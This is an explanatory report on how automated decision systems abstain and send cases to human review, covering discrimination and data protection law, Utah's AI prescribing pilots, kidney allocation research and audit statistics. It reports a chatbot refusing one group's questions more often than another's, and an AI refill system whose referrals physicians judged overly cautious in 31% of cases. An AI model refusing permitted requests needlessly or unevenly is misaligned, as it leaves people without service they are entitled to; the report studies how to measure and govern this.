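The chatbot refuses 20 of A's questions (10%) and 40 of B's (20%). The 160 pairs with the same result provide no evidence about unequal treatment. In the other 40, the chatbot refuses only B's question 30 times and only A's 10 times. If identity made no difference, these 40 would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 tests. The lender should then read the 30 questions refused only for B, and repeat them with the relevant policy in the prompt to find out whether missing information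 or a rule is the likelier cause.

The lender should repeat the whole test whenever its supplier changes the model and compare the results question by question. The total number of refusals could stay the same even if different applicants go without an answer.

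## Meeting the legal duties that apply to abstaining

The lender applies the same threshold to everyone, but this sends a quarter of group B and only a tenth of group A to manual review. Discrimination law determines whether that gap is lawful, while rules on automated decisions and credit applications determine the lender's duties to each applicant sent to review.

### Whether the threshold discriminates under the UK Equality Act

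The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, including lenders. It protects characteristics such as race, sex, disability, age and religion. Seasonal work is not a protected characteristic, so if group B were seasonal workers, they would have a claim only if the threshold also put a protected group at a disadvantage. If group B is instead an ethnic minority, its applicants can bring a claim whether or not an abstention counts as a decision, because the Act covers how a lender provides its service.

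Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Apart from a few exceptions in the Act, a lender cannot justify it, even with good motives. Sargeant and colleagues think a confidence threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because UK courts have generally required a criterion to match the characteristic exactly, as pregnancy matches being female. A model's uncertainty matches ethnicity only loosely, because it also depends on data quality, conflicting details in a file and how well the model fits. They accept that the question is still open, because some legal scholars argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly by relying on a close proxy.

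Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. It has three steps:

1. The lender applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone. The abstention rule is one.
2. The rule puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage.
3. The lender cannot show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

At the second step, Sargeant and colleagues argue that it is enough for a group to be diverted more often into a slower and less consistent process. Group B's applicants are 2.5 times as likely as A's to be diverted. Reviewers get 10% of B's withheld files wrong, whereas the model would get 36% wrong, so the lender could argue that review helps these applicants. But the 320 diverted B applicants a week whom the model would have decided correctly gain nothing from review, and if reviewers err on 10% of their files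 too, 32 of them get a wrong decision because of it.

### Justifying the threshold

The lender's best defence is at the third step. The lender aims to make fewer wrong decisions, which is plainly legitimate, but it has to show that abstaining achieves this. If reviewers reach every file, abstaining cuts the wrong decisions on group B from 300 a week to 170. The figure of 170 depends on the reviewers' 10% error rate, so the lender needs to measure their error rate on group B's withheld files.

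Sargeant and colleagues doubt that human review reduces errors, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They rely on the bail study by Angelova and colleagues and describe its findings as being about lenders.

The lender must also show that no less discriminatory alternative would do. Sargeant and colleagues name three.

If the model were underconfident about B's files, recalibration would release some of them. Sargeant and colleagues say that a correctable fault like this strengthens the claim. But if the model is wrong on 28% of B's files just below the threshold, as in the earlier example, recalibration would not release them, and the lender has a good answer to the claim.

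**Separate thresholds** for each group could equalize the abstention rates, but wrong decisions on B would rise from 170 to 213 a week. The lender could reasonably argue that this defeats its aim. The change would also carry a legal risk, since treating two applicants with the same confidence score differently because of their ethnicity looks much more like direct discrimination than applying a single threshold does.

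Sargeant and colleagues prefer **selective friction** to abstention. Under selective friction, the reviewer sees the uncertain prediction with a warning. They think this is more likely to count as proportionate because it keeps information that abstention discards and keeps everyone in the same process.

That argument fits an office where a person decides every case with the model's advice, but the lender's system decides 87% of cases by itself. Showing reviewers the uncertain predictions would give them more information, but B's applicants would still go to manual review 2.5 times as often. Friction would remove the separate track only if the lender had people decide every application or let the system decide the doubtful ones.

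Sargeant and colleagues' main worry about friction is that a loan officer will see a warning and, out of prejudice or distrust of the model, deny a loan the model leaned towards approving. If warnings appear more often on a protected group's files and lead to more of these denials, friction itself may be unlawful indirect discrimination. The lender would then have to consider more informative warnings, training, or requiring reviewers to record why they overrode the model.

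Officials may also ignore warnings. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores at sentencing if the scores came with written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues think those warnings are unlikely to make judges sceptical, because judges can do little to evaluate such a tool and tend to anchor on the score they see. The researchers conclude that friction is legally safer but leave open whether it produces better decisions.

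Faster review is another obvious alternative. A delay of a few days is a small disadvantage compared with 130 fewer wrong decisions a week, but a growing backlog is much harder to justify. If the lender stops the backlog from growing by letting the system decide some of A's doubtful files, it should record why, because this shortens the wait for B but widens the gap between the groups.

### The extra duty on public bodies

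Public authorities, such as benefit offices and police forces, have a further duty under section 149 of the Act to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In the *Bridges* case (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the court did not require proof that the software was biased.

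The duty applies when a public body buys a system and for as long as it uses it. Sargeant and colleagues think that a body which never asks its supplier about calibration within groups is unlikely to have met the duty. By the same reasoning, a benefit office that has never counted its abstentions by group would find it hard to show that it had met the duty, even if the counts would have been equal. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate.

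### What the lender owes the person who is waiting

The four sets of rules below deal with how an institution treats each person, and none sets a standard for how it should distribute its abstentions between groups. The table gives short answers to three questions about an abstention.

| Law | Is abstaining a decision? | Must the person be told? | Does sending the case to a human satisfy the law? |
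|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | Probably not, if a prompt review follows | Not about the abstention | Yes, if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful |
| EU data protection law | Probably not, unless it settles the outcome | Not about the abstention | Yes, unless the reviewer relies heavily on the score |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The Act does not say | Yes, that a high-risk system is in use | No, because people must also oversee the cases the system decides |
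| US credit law | No | Of the outcome or of missing information, normally within 30 days | No, because the deadline still applies |

### UK rules on automated decisions

UK law used to prohibit most decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if no human was meaningfully involved, as Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, and does not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

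Companies may now make such decisions by default, but tighter restrictions apply if they use "special category" data, which includes ethnicity and health. The lender would therefore face the tighter restrictions if it set thresholds by ethnicity. For every significant automated decision, the company must give the person information about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

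These safeguards cover the 8,700 applications a week that the lender's system decides. If 2% of those applicants asked for human intervention, the reviewers would have 174 more files a week, and they already can't finish the withheld ones.

The new articles do not mention abstention. Waiting a few days for a reviewer probably has no significant effect on an applicant, but a wait that makes them lose a house might. The safeguards no longer apply once a reviewer has decided the case and was meaningfully involved in doing so.

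The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can do so in regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, issued draft guidance in March 2026. It took comments until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. A reviewer who clears hundreds of files a day by agreeing with the model may not qualify. Sargeant and colleagues worry that companies will add such a reviewer just to avoid the safeguards. They recommend recording whether the reviewer agreed with each prediction and why.

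Adding a reviewer can also increase the risk under the Equality Act if the reviewer is biased, and it can leave the applicant with fewer rights. The right to meaningful information about a system's logic now covers only the decisions to which the safeguards apply. An applicant whose case goes to a reviewer may therefore have no right to learn how the model contributed, although an applicant denied by the system can ask how it reached that result.

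### Article 22 of the EU's GDPR

The EU has kept the stricter approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

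In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for someone whom the bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. If the Court had accepted this, neither company would have had to explain the result properly, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

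The test therefore depends on how much the score influences the outcome, not just on whether a human is involved. Reviewers cannot rely on a prediction that the lender hides from them. But if they rejected nearly everyone whose file arrived with an abstention message, the abstention would in effect be the decision, and Article 22 would probably apply.

*SCHUFA* also makes selective friction riskier in the EU. A reviewer who sees "probably deny" and nearly always follows it is drawing strongly on the prediction, even with a warning beside it. Compared with abstention, friction may therefore be easier to defend under the UK Equality Act but harder to keep outside Article 22.

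People subject to automated decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The GDPR does not require a separate notice that a system abstained.

These rules may change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on amending the GDPR. The member states still had to negotiate the final text, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

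### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's credit or their eligibility for public benefits. These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them as follows:

| System | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
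| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private system installed before the relevant start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. A lender that installs its model in 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. It is unclear whether a new threshold would count as a significant change.

**Accuracy.** *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently. It sets no accuracy figure and no rule for counting withheld cases. The lender's model errs on 4.7% of the cases it decides, but would err on 8.3% if it decided them all. A supplier that quoted only the first figure would make the model look more accurate than it would be across all cases, so a buyer should also ask what share of cases it decides.

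**Human oversight.** Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Sending 1,300 uncertain cases to reviewers does not meet this duty if nobody watches the 8,700 that the system decides, which include 408 errors. The institution using the system must also give overseers the training, authority and support they need, according to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. A lender whose reviewers fall further behind every week would struggle to show that it supports them properly.

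**Logging.** High-risk systems must record events automatically, and AI Act Pilot explains that the institutions using them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. The Act does not expressly require an entry for each abstention. Six months is too short for the lender's purposes, because many borrowers who default will do so later than that.

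An institution that uses a high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people so. The rule, reproduced by activeMind.legal, does not appear to exclude people whose cases the system abstains on. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. The institution need not disclose in the notice that the system abstained.

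The right to an explanation covers significant decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. If the reviewer never sees the prediction, the lender can argue that the decision was not based on any output. That argument is much weaker if the reviewer sees the prediction with a warning. The lender's choice between abstaining and showing a warning may therefore determine whether a rejected applicant can demand an explanation.

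The right may not be usable yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it starts on 2 August 2026, and the postponement does not cover it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, and it is doubtful that any system counts as high-risk before then.

The Act now makes differences in abstention rates easier to measure, though it does not limit them. The 2026 amendment lets institutions that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only developers could do so. Comparing abstention rates between ethnic groups seems to qualify.

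### US deadlines and notices

American credit law deals with delay much more directly. Regulation B, which the CFPB issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets the 30-day limit. An abstention does not meet the deadline, and sending the file to a reviewer does not extend it. Once the lender's backlog made reviews late, B's applicants would be 2.5 times as likely as A's to receive a late answer, and each late answer would be a violation regardless of the applicant's group.

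If a reviewer needs bank statements, the lender can treat the application as incomplete and ask for them in writing. The notice must warn that the lender will not consider the application further without the information. The lender must also make a reasonable effort to obtain what it needs. The rule is meant for information that the applicant can supply, so a lender should not use it to delay a decision when the file is complete but the model's prediction is uncertain.

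The lender need not tell the applicant that the model abstained, but if the reviewer denies the loan, the applicant is entitled to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, failure to reach a qualifying score is not an acceptable reason, and "the system was uncertain" would be no better. Under the CFPB's official commentary, if a score falls in the "gray band" and a person then denies the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's assessment. A lender can hide the prediction from its reviewers, but it must still consult the model when it writes the denial notice.

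### Disparate impact in the United States

It is less certain whether B's applicants could challenge the gap itself. A lending policy has a disparate impact if it has discriminatory effects without a legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended them. Regulation B had recognised disparate-impact claims since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, published by the consumer advocacy group NCLC. The CFPB ended that recognition in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act. The FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

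The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued over the CFPB's rule on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

The rule leaves other laws in place. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) lists the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and state laws on disparate impact. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules against discrimination. For now, a lender's exposure depends a good deal on the kinds of loans it makes and where. A lender operating in several states would be wise to prepare the kind of justification the UK requires, with evidence that the reviews work and that it has considered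 alternatives.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal under federal law, so a lender that set a separate threshold for each racial group would be taking a serious risk, even if it meant to help group B. In a suit against New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, the Mortgage Bankers Association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Better data on group B's applicants and faster reviews would reduce the harm from the gap without requiring the lender to consider anyone's race.

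## Writing the abstention policy and assigning responsibility

Credit deadlines and discrimination law limit what the lender may do with its threshold but don't determine where to set it. If nobody else chooses the threshold, the developers who tune the model will. They can measure how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how many applicants should wait to prevent one wrong decision.

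Suppose a manager asks the developers to stop the lender's backlog from growing, and the developers let the system decide the 300 group A files closest to the threshold. Each week, 300 fewer people wait, but the lender makes 36 more wrong decisions, because the system gets 66 of these files wrong and reviewers would have got 30 wrong. This may well be the best use of the reviewers' time, but it puts more risk on applicants who will never hear about the change, so someone responsible for how those applicants are treated should approve it.

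### Who controls the threshold in Utah's refill pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, the system declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases and passed them to physicians. The physicians considered 31% of those referrals "overly cautious", or about nine of every 100 requests. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

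Utah's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Both views are reasonable, but it is unclear whose should prevail. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the state's written approval for changes to Doctronic's safety plan. Under that plan, the system refers cases whose complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The plan gives no figures for these thresholds, so Doctronic could argue that moving them does not change the plan. If the plan stated them, the company would need the state's approval to move them.

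Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of a related problem, which TechTarget calls "scope creep". Once an institution has accepted a system, the supplier may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the original version received.

### What the policy has to settle

The policy should state **the costs** as numbers and name the people who proposed and approved them. The lender's figures are 10 for a wrong decision, 1 for a review and 0 for the applicant's wait. The zero is the easiest to overlook because nobody has to enter it, but changing it would also move the threshold.

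People who understand the harm should see these figures before the system starts. In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had not acted alone, because its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency regulating an industry must join any such agreement. But the board's physicians had not taken part, and the office later set up a joint working group with them. The lender could avoid a similar dispute by consulting its reviewers and complaints staff first.

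**The sharing rule** needs a reason that evidence could disprove. For example, the lender might keep one threshold for everyone because this gives the lowest total cost of errors and reviews. If reviewers were then found to be wrong on 30% of group B's files, that reason would no longer hold and the lender would have to reconsider the rule.

**The review capacity and the longest wait** must be consistent. If 1,000 reviews a week must clear every file within 20 days, the queue can never hold more than about 2,850 files. The lender already has 3,000 files in its queue, so it could not meet a 20-day limit even at the start.

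When a system abstains, the person should be told that a human will decide, that this is not a refusal, and when to expect an answer. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. But if the system cannot identify the patient or read the prescription label, it abstains without deferring to a human. It tells the patient that it can't help and gives a technical support email address. The company's monthly reports must count accepted and denied requests, but a patient turned away at this step might appear in neither count.

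A person waiting for a decision has no denial to appeal, so the policy should give them other options, such as asking for priority because of hardship or complaining to someone outside the reviewing team who can order a decision by a fixed date.

**Responsibility for errors** can be hard to assign when a supplier, an institution and a reviewer are all involved. Under the Doctronic agreement, Utah's licensing division will not act against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorized, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. Mello considered the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. Utah's later agreement with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, is firmer because it forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs (Utah Office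 of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The lender should name a manager who is responsible for automated decisions, and it should not blame reviewers for mistakes on files they had no time to read.

**Changes to the threshold** should require a signed and dated document. Nolla's agreement allows changes to its safety plan only if all parties sign. Publishing the changes also helps outsiders tell which rules are in force. For the second phase, Doctronic's agreement requires physicians to check every decision for 1,000 patients after the prescriptions go out, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample. The parties may have amended the agreement or the report may be mistaken, and a dated public version would show which.

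**The trigger for a change or a halt** needs a numerical threshold and a method of counting. Doctronic's agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for them. In the first five months, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The figure is 97% if agreement from either that physician or a second one counts. With a threshold of 95%, the system would fail by the first method and pass by the second. The company's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has started an independent review.

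A halt also requires another way to decide the cases. If the lender stopped all automated decisions, its reviewers would need ten weeks to get through one week's applications. It can realistically only halt automated decisions for one kind of case at a time, or return to an earlier version of the model.

### Two starting presumptions

The lender's system decides every application unless its confidence is too low. The opposite default is for people to decide every case until evidence supports automating that kind of case. The lender's approach depends on confidence being low when the system is likely to be wrong, so it offers no protection against mistakes made with high confidence. Having people decide until then can catch those mistakes, but it requires far more reviewers at the start.

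Utah's acne pilot, which began in October 2026, follows the second presumption. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that it has three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
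| 2 | Runs to 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | The rest, until October 2027 | Reviews a sample each week |

Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription from reaching a patient. The later stages can detect a pattern of errors and limit how long it lasts. The pilot also limits the AI to choosing from preapproved topical treatments for adults whose acne is not severe.

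A hundred patients is not much evidence. If a physician found no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, but it is more worrying for Doctronic, whose first phase covers 250 patients and about 190 drugs, including blood thinners. With little more than one patient per drug on average, that phase can show whether the process works in general, but not whether it is safe for each drug.

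Requiring evidence for each kind of case creates its own fairness problem, because rarer kinds take longer to qualify for automation. Suppose the lender wanted 300 reviewed applications of each kind before automating it. Workers of a type that submits 100 applications a week would qualify in three weeks, while those of a type that submits five a week would need 60. The lender could shorten the longer wait by reviewing all of the rarer workers' applications first, or by accepting evidence from a broader category.

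Human decisions suit accusations of fraud as the default, for the reasons seen in Michigan, while automated decisions are easier to defend as the default for payments to people who have no other income. One system can use both defaults, as TOTAL does by accepting some mortgage applications automatically but leaving every denial to a human underwriter. The lender could require human decisions for a new kind of applicant until it has enough results.

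### Certifying one kind of case at a time

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) developed a way to choose which kinds of case to automate. They studied kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30% of which never reach a patient. Organizations normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. If a kidney is hard to place, they may offer it out of sequence before it deteriorates, but this bypasses people higher on the list.

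The researchers predicted the probability p that someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They gave a cost of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence, and a cost of β to bypassing the list unnecessarily. Keeping the kidney in sequence therefore costs 1 − p on average, and bypassing the list costs β × p. The two are equal when

p = 1 ÷ (1 + β).

With β at 0.5, the cut-off is two-thirds. Someone who thought an unfair bypass was as bad as a wasted kidney would set β at 1, which gives a cut-off of one-half. The formula makes this value judgment explicit, so people who disagree with it can argue about β.

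Each rule in the model covers kidneys with similar features, such as donor age and kidney function, and has a range of plausible values for p. The system acts only if the whole range is on one side of the cut-off. These examples come from one of the study's two sets of rules:

| Plausible range for p | Result |
|---|---|
| 92–94% | Keep in sequence |
| 50–66% | Offer out of sequence |
| 49–71% | Abstain, because the range includes 67% |
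| 3–7% | Offer out of sequence |

The second row shows how this differs from the lender's threshold. The odds for those kidneys are close to 50/50, but the system acts because there is enough evidence about which option would do less harm. The lender's system would withhold a decision on a case with a 60% chance of repayment, no matter how much data supported the 60%. Pollack and colleagues' method suits decisions in which a reviewer could not predict the outcome any better, while the lender's suits cases in which a reviewer can find out more.

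When one set of rules gave a clear answer and the other abstained, the system used the clear answer. It deferred when both abstained or when they disagreed. In a test on 21,574 past kidneys, it resolved 20,181 and deferred 1,393, or 6.5%. Deferrals peaked at 16.0% among kidneys of middling quality.

To check whether past practice was right, Pollack and colleagues had a language model compare the 113 rules with published medical research. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending the cases covered by another 43 to physicians, and considering the opposite action for the other eight. Six of those eight concerned acute kidney injury. Past decision-makers often turned down kidneys with this injury, but recent studies suggest that many work well after transplant.

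This audit left 17,471 of the 20,181 resolved kidneys eligible for automation and raised the share of all kidneys needing human attention from 6.5% to 19%. An institution that planned its staffing before such an audit would hire far too few reviewers. The 17,471 figure depends on the language model's judgment, which the researchers present as a proof of concept for physicians to check. Nobody has used the system to place kidneys. In the test, a more complex model was used in place of human reviewers, and it was right on 70% of the deferred kidneys.

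The lender could use the same audit even if it keeps its own threshold. A few experts can read 113 rules but could never read every file. They might find a rule that treats gaps between jobs as a sign of default, and ask whether the rule reflects seasonal workers' actual repayments or only the lender's past reluctance to lend to them.

### Testing the whole workflow

A policy can contain a sensible threshold and still fail because of the reviewing. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing the system and its reviewers together. Their framework, from the company Scale AI, works in four steps:

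1. The institution defines a successful result, the share of cases that must succeed, and the cost of human review.
2. It runs the AI on a set of representative cases and calculates how different review policies would perform.
3. It picks the cheapest policy that reaches the target. If none does, the AI does not qualify.
4. It freezes that policy and tests it on new cases. This matters because the best of many candidate policies may have won partly by luck.

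The researchers tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. A hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would pay for 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases.

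A target of 76% is low for medical work, and the results depend on the assumptions about reviewers that the institution supplies. But the lender can use the method to check its own promises. If reviewers take the 1,000 files where they help most, the lender makes 574 wrong decisions a week and gets 94.3% of applications right. A promise of 95% would allow only 500 wrong decisions. Even if reviewers handled all 1,300 withheld files, the lender would need about 760 more reviews to reach 95%. The total would be more than twice its capacity, so it should promise less or find better reviewers.

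### Whether to treat abstention as a budget

For Chatrath and colleagues, the reliability target determines the amount of review. An institution could instead fix the amount first, for example at 1,000 reviews a week, and then share it out.

A review budget makes trade-offs visible. Once everyone knows there are 1,000 reviews, a manager who wants more for one kind of applicant has to say who will get fewer. The budget is also easy to enforce, because outsiders can count reviews much more easily than they can judge whether a system was cautious enough. And it discourages an institution from promising reviews that nobody has time to do.

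But a fixed review limit doesn't adjust when more cases are uncertain. Suppose a payroll company sends faulty data and 2,000 files fall below 80% confidence in one week. With a strict limit of 1,000 reviews, the system has to guess on the other 1,000. If it gets 30% of them wrong, it makes 300 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if reviewers had handled those files.

In a quiet week, only 700 files might fall below the threshold. Reviewers who must fill a quota would take another 300, on which the system is wrong only 15% of the time. They would prevent 15 errors, worth 150 units, at a cost of 300 units, and 300 people would wait for little benefit. If managers judge reviewers by the number of files they finish, reviewers also have a reason to choose easy ones.

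Separate quotas for each kind of case can make this worse. A quota of 6.5% in every quality band would have forced the kidney system to act on more than half of the middling kidneys it would otherwise have deferred. There is also a moral objection, because Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception implies that someone facing serious harm on weak evidence has a claim to proper care even if the week's reviews have run out.

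A flexible budget lets the lender keep most of the advantages. Overtime at time and a half raises the cost of a review from 1 to 1.5. Adding 1 for the reviewer's own mistakes gives 2.5, so an overtime review is worth its cost when the system's chance of error is above 25%. Reviewers should therefore see every file above 25%, even in busy weeks. They can take files between 20% and 25% when they have time, but should never use spare time for files below 20%.

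### A policy for the lender

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Costs | A wrong approval or denial counts as 10, a review as 1, an overtime review as 1.5, and a wait of up to 20 days as 0. The finance director and the head of complaints proposed these figures, and the credit committee approved them. |
| Threshold | The system decides a case if its chance of error is 20% or less. Reviewers take every case above 25%. They take cases in between when they have room, and the system decides the rest within two days. |
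| Sharing | Everyone has the same threshold, because this gives the lowest total cost of errors and reviews. The committee will reconsider if reviews stop being worth their cost for any group. |
| Capacity | 1,000 reviews a week, plus up to 300 on overtime. |
| Longest wait | 20 days from a complete application. |
| Notice | Within two days, the lender tells the applicant that a person will decide, that this is not a refusal, what is missing, when to expect an answer and whom to contact. |
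| Contesting | Applicants may send evidence, ask for priority because of hardship, or complain to the complaints team, which can order a decision within three days. Anyone the system denies may ask for a reviewer. |
| Changes | Only the committee may change the costs or the threshold, in writing, after seeing the expected effect on each group's waits and errors. |
| Warning | The committee meets within two days if the queue passes 2,000 files or the system withholds more than 2,000 in a week. |
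| Halt | The duty manager stops automated decisions on any kind of case where checks find the system wrong more than 20% of the time. Only the committee may restart them. |

The zero assigned to waiting is the weakest figure in this policy. The lender could improve it by asking applicants what they lost because of the delay, and should do so early because group B's applicants are the most likely to wait.

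The lender must also clear at least 1,000 files from its queue before the policy takes effect, probably with temporary reviewers. Otherwise a warning would already be triggered on the first day, and the lender could not keep its 20-day promise.

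## Auditing abstentions

The lender's policy specifies who must act when its abstentions go wrong, but those people need an audit to discover the problem. Some of the evidence is easy to collect, but the rest is missing from ordinary logs because the lender does not see what its system would have decided on a withheld file or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### What to record for each case

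The log needs an entry for every application, including those the system decides, since an abstention rate depends on both. The entry for a seasonal worker might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 72% | Shows how doubtful the case was |
| Threshold in force | 80% | Shows whether the rule called for an abstention |
| Reason | Seasonal income, few similar cases | Separates thin data from missing documents |
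| Destination | Named reviewer for irregular incomes | Shows whether anyone was responsible for the file |
| Waiting time | Withheld on 2 March, decided on 18 March | Allows a comparison of delays between groups |
| Final outcome | Approved, repaid in full | Shows whether the decision was right |

The lender should also record the model version and the answer the system withheld. It can keep applicants' group membership in a separate file that auditors can open but reviewers can't.

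An auditor who has the confidence and the threshold can work out which cases the system should have withheld. If a file with 86% confidence was above the threshold but still went to the queue, either the log is wrong or somebody is diverting applications by hand.

Average waiting times can mislead because the slowest files have no finishing date yet. Suppose the system withholds 500 group B files in a week. After 20 days, reviewers have decided 300, 50 applicants have withdrawn and 150 are still waiting. The wait for the 300 decided files might average 12 days, but only 60% of the applicants got a decision within the promised 20 days. The auditor should report that 60%, and count withdrawals separately for each group, because the dishonest lender that Rabanser and colleagues imagine succeeds when unwanted applicants give up.

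### How many cases a comparison needs

Two groups' abstention rates will differ a little by chance. To tell a rate of p₁ in one group from p₂ in another, an auditor needs roughly this many cases from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so if the true rates were equal, the test would wrongly report a difference in 5% of audits. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of this size in 80% of audits. For rates of 10% and 13%, each group needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 cases.

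| Rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 25% | 97 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 13% | 1,770 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |

The lender could confirm its own gap between 10% and 25% from a single day's applications. A group that submits 40 applications a week is much harder to audit, because it would take 44 weeks to supply 1,770 cases. If the auditor compares it with a far larger group, about 985 cases from the small group are enough, but collecting them still takes 25 weeks.

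Comparing error rates takes longer because the auditor must wait for outcomes, and a borrower may not default for a year or more. Telling a selective error of 4% from one of 8% takes about 550 decided cases with known outcomes per group. The sample-size formula assumes that cases are independent, so someone who applies three times should count once.

Frequent testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the groups' true rates are equal and the lender tests each month's data separately at 5% significance, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

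Large samples can reveal gaps that hardly matter. With a full year of applications, the lender could detect a gap of 0.3 percentage points. It should therefore decide in advance how large a gap it will tolerate, and apply that limit to the part of the gap that group B's higher error rate does not explain.

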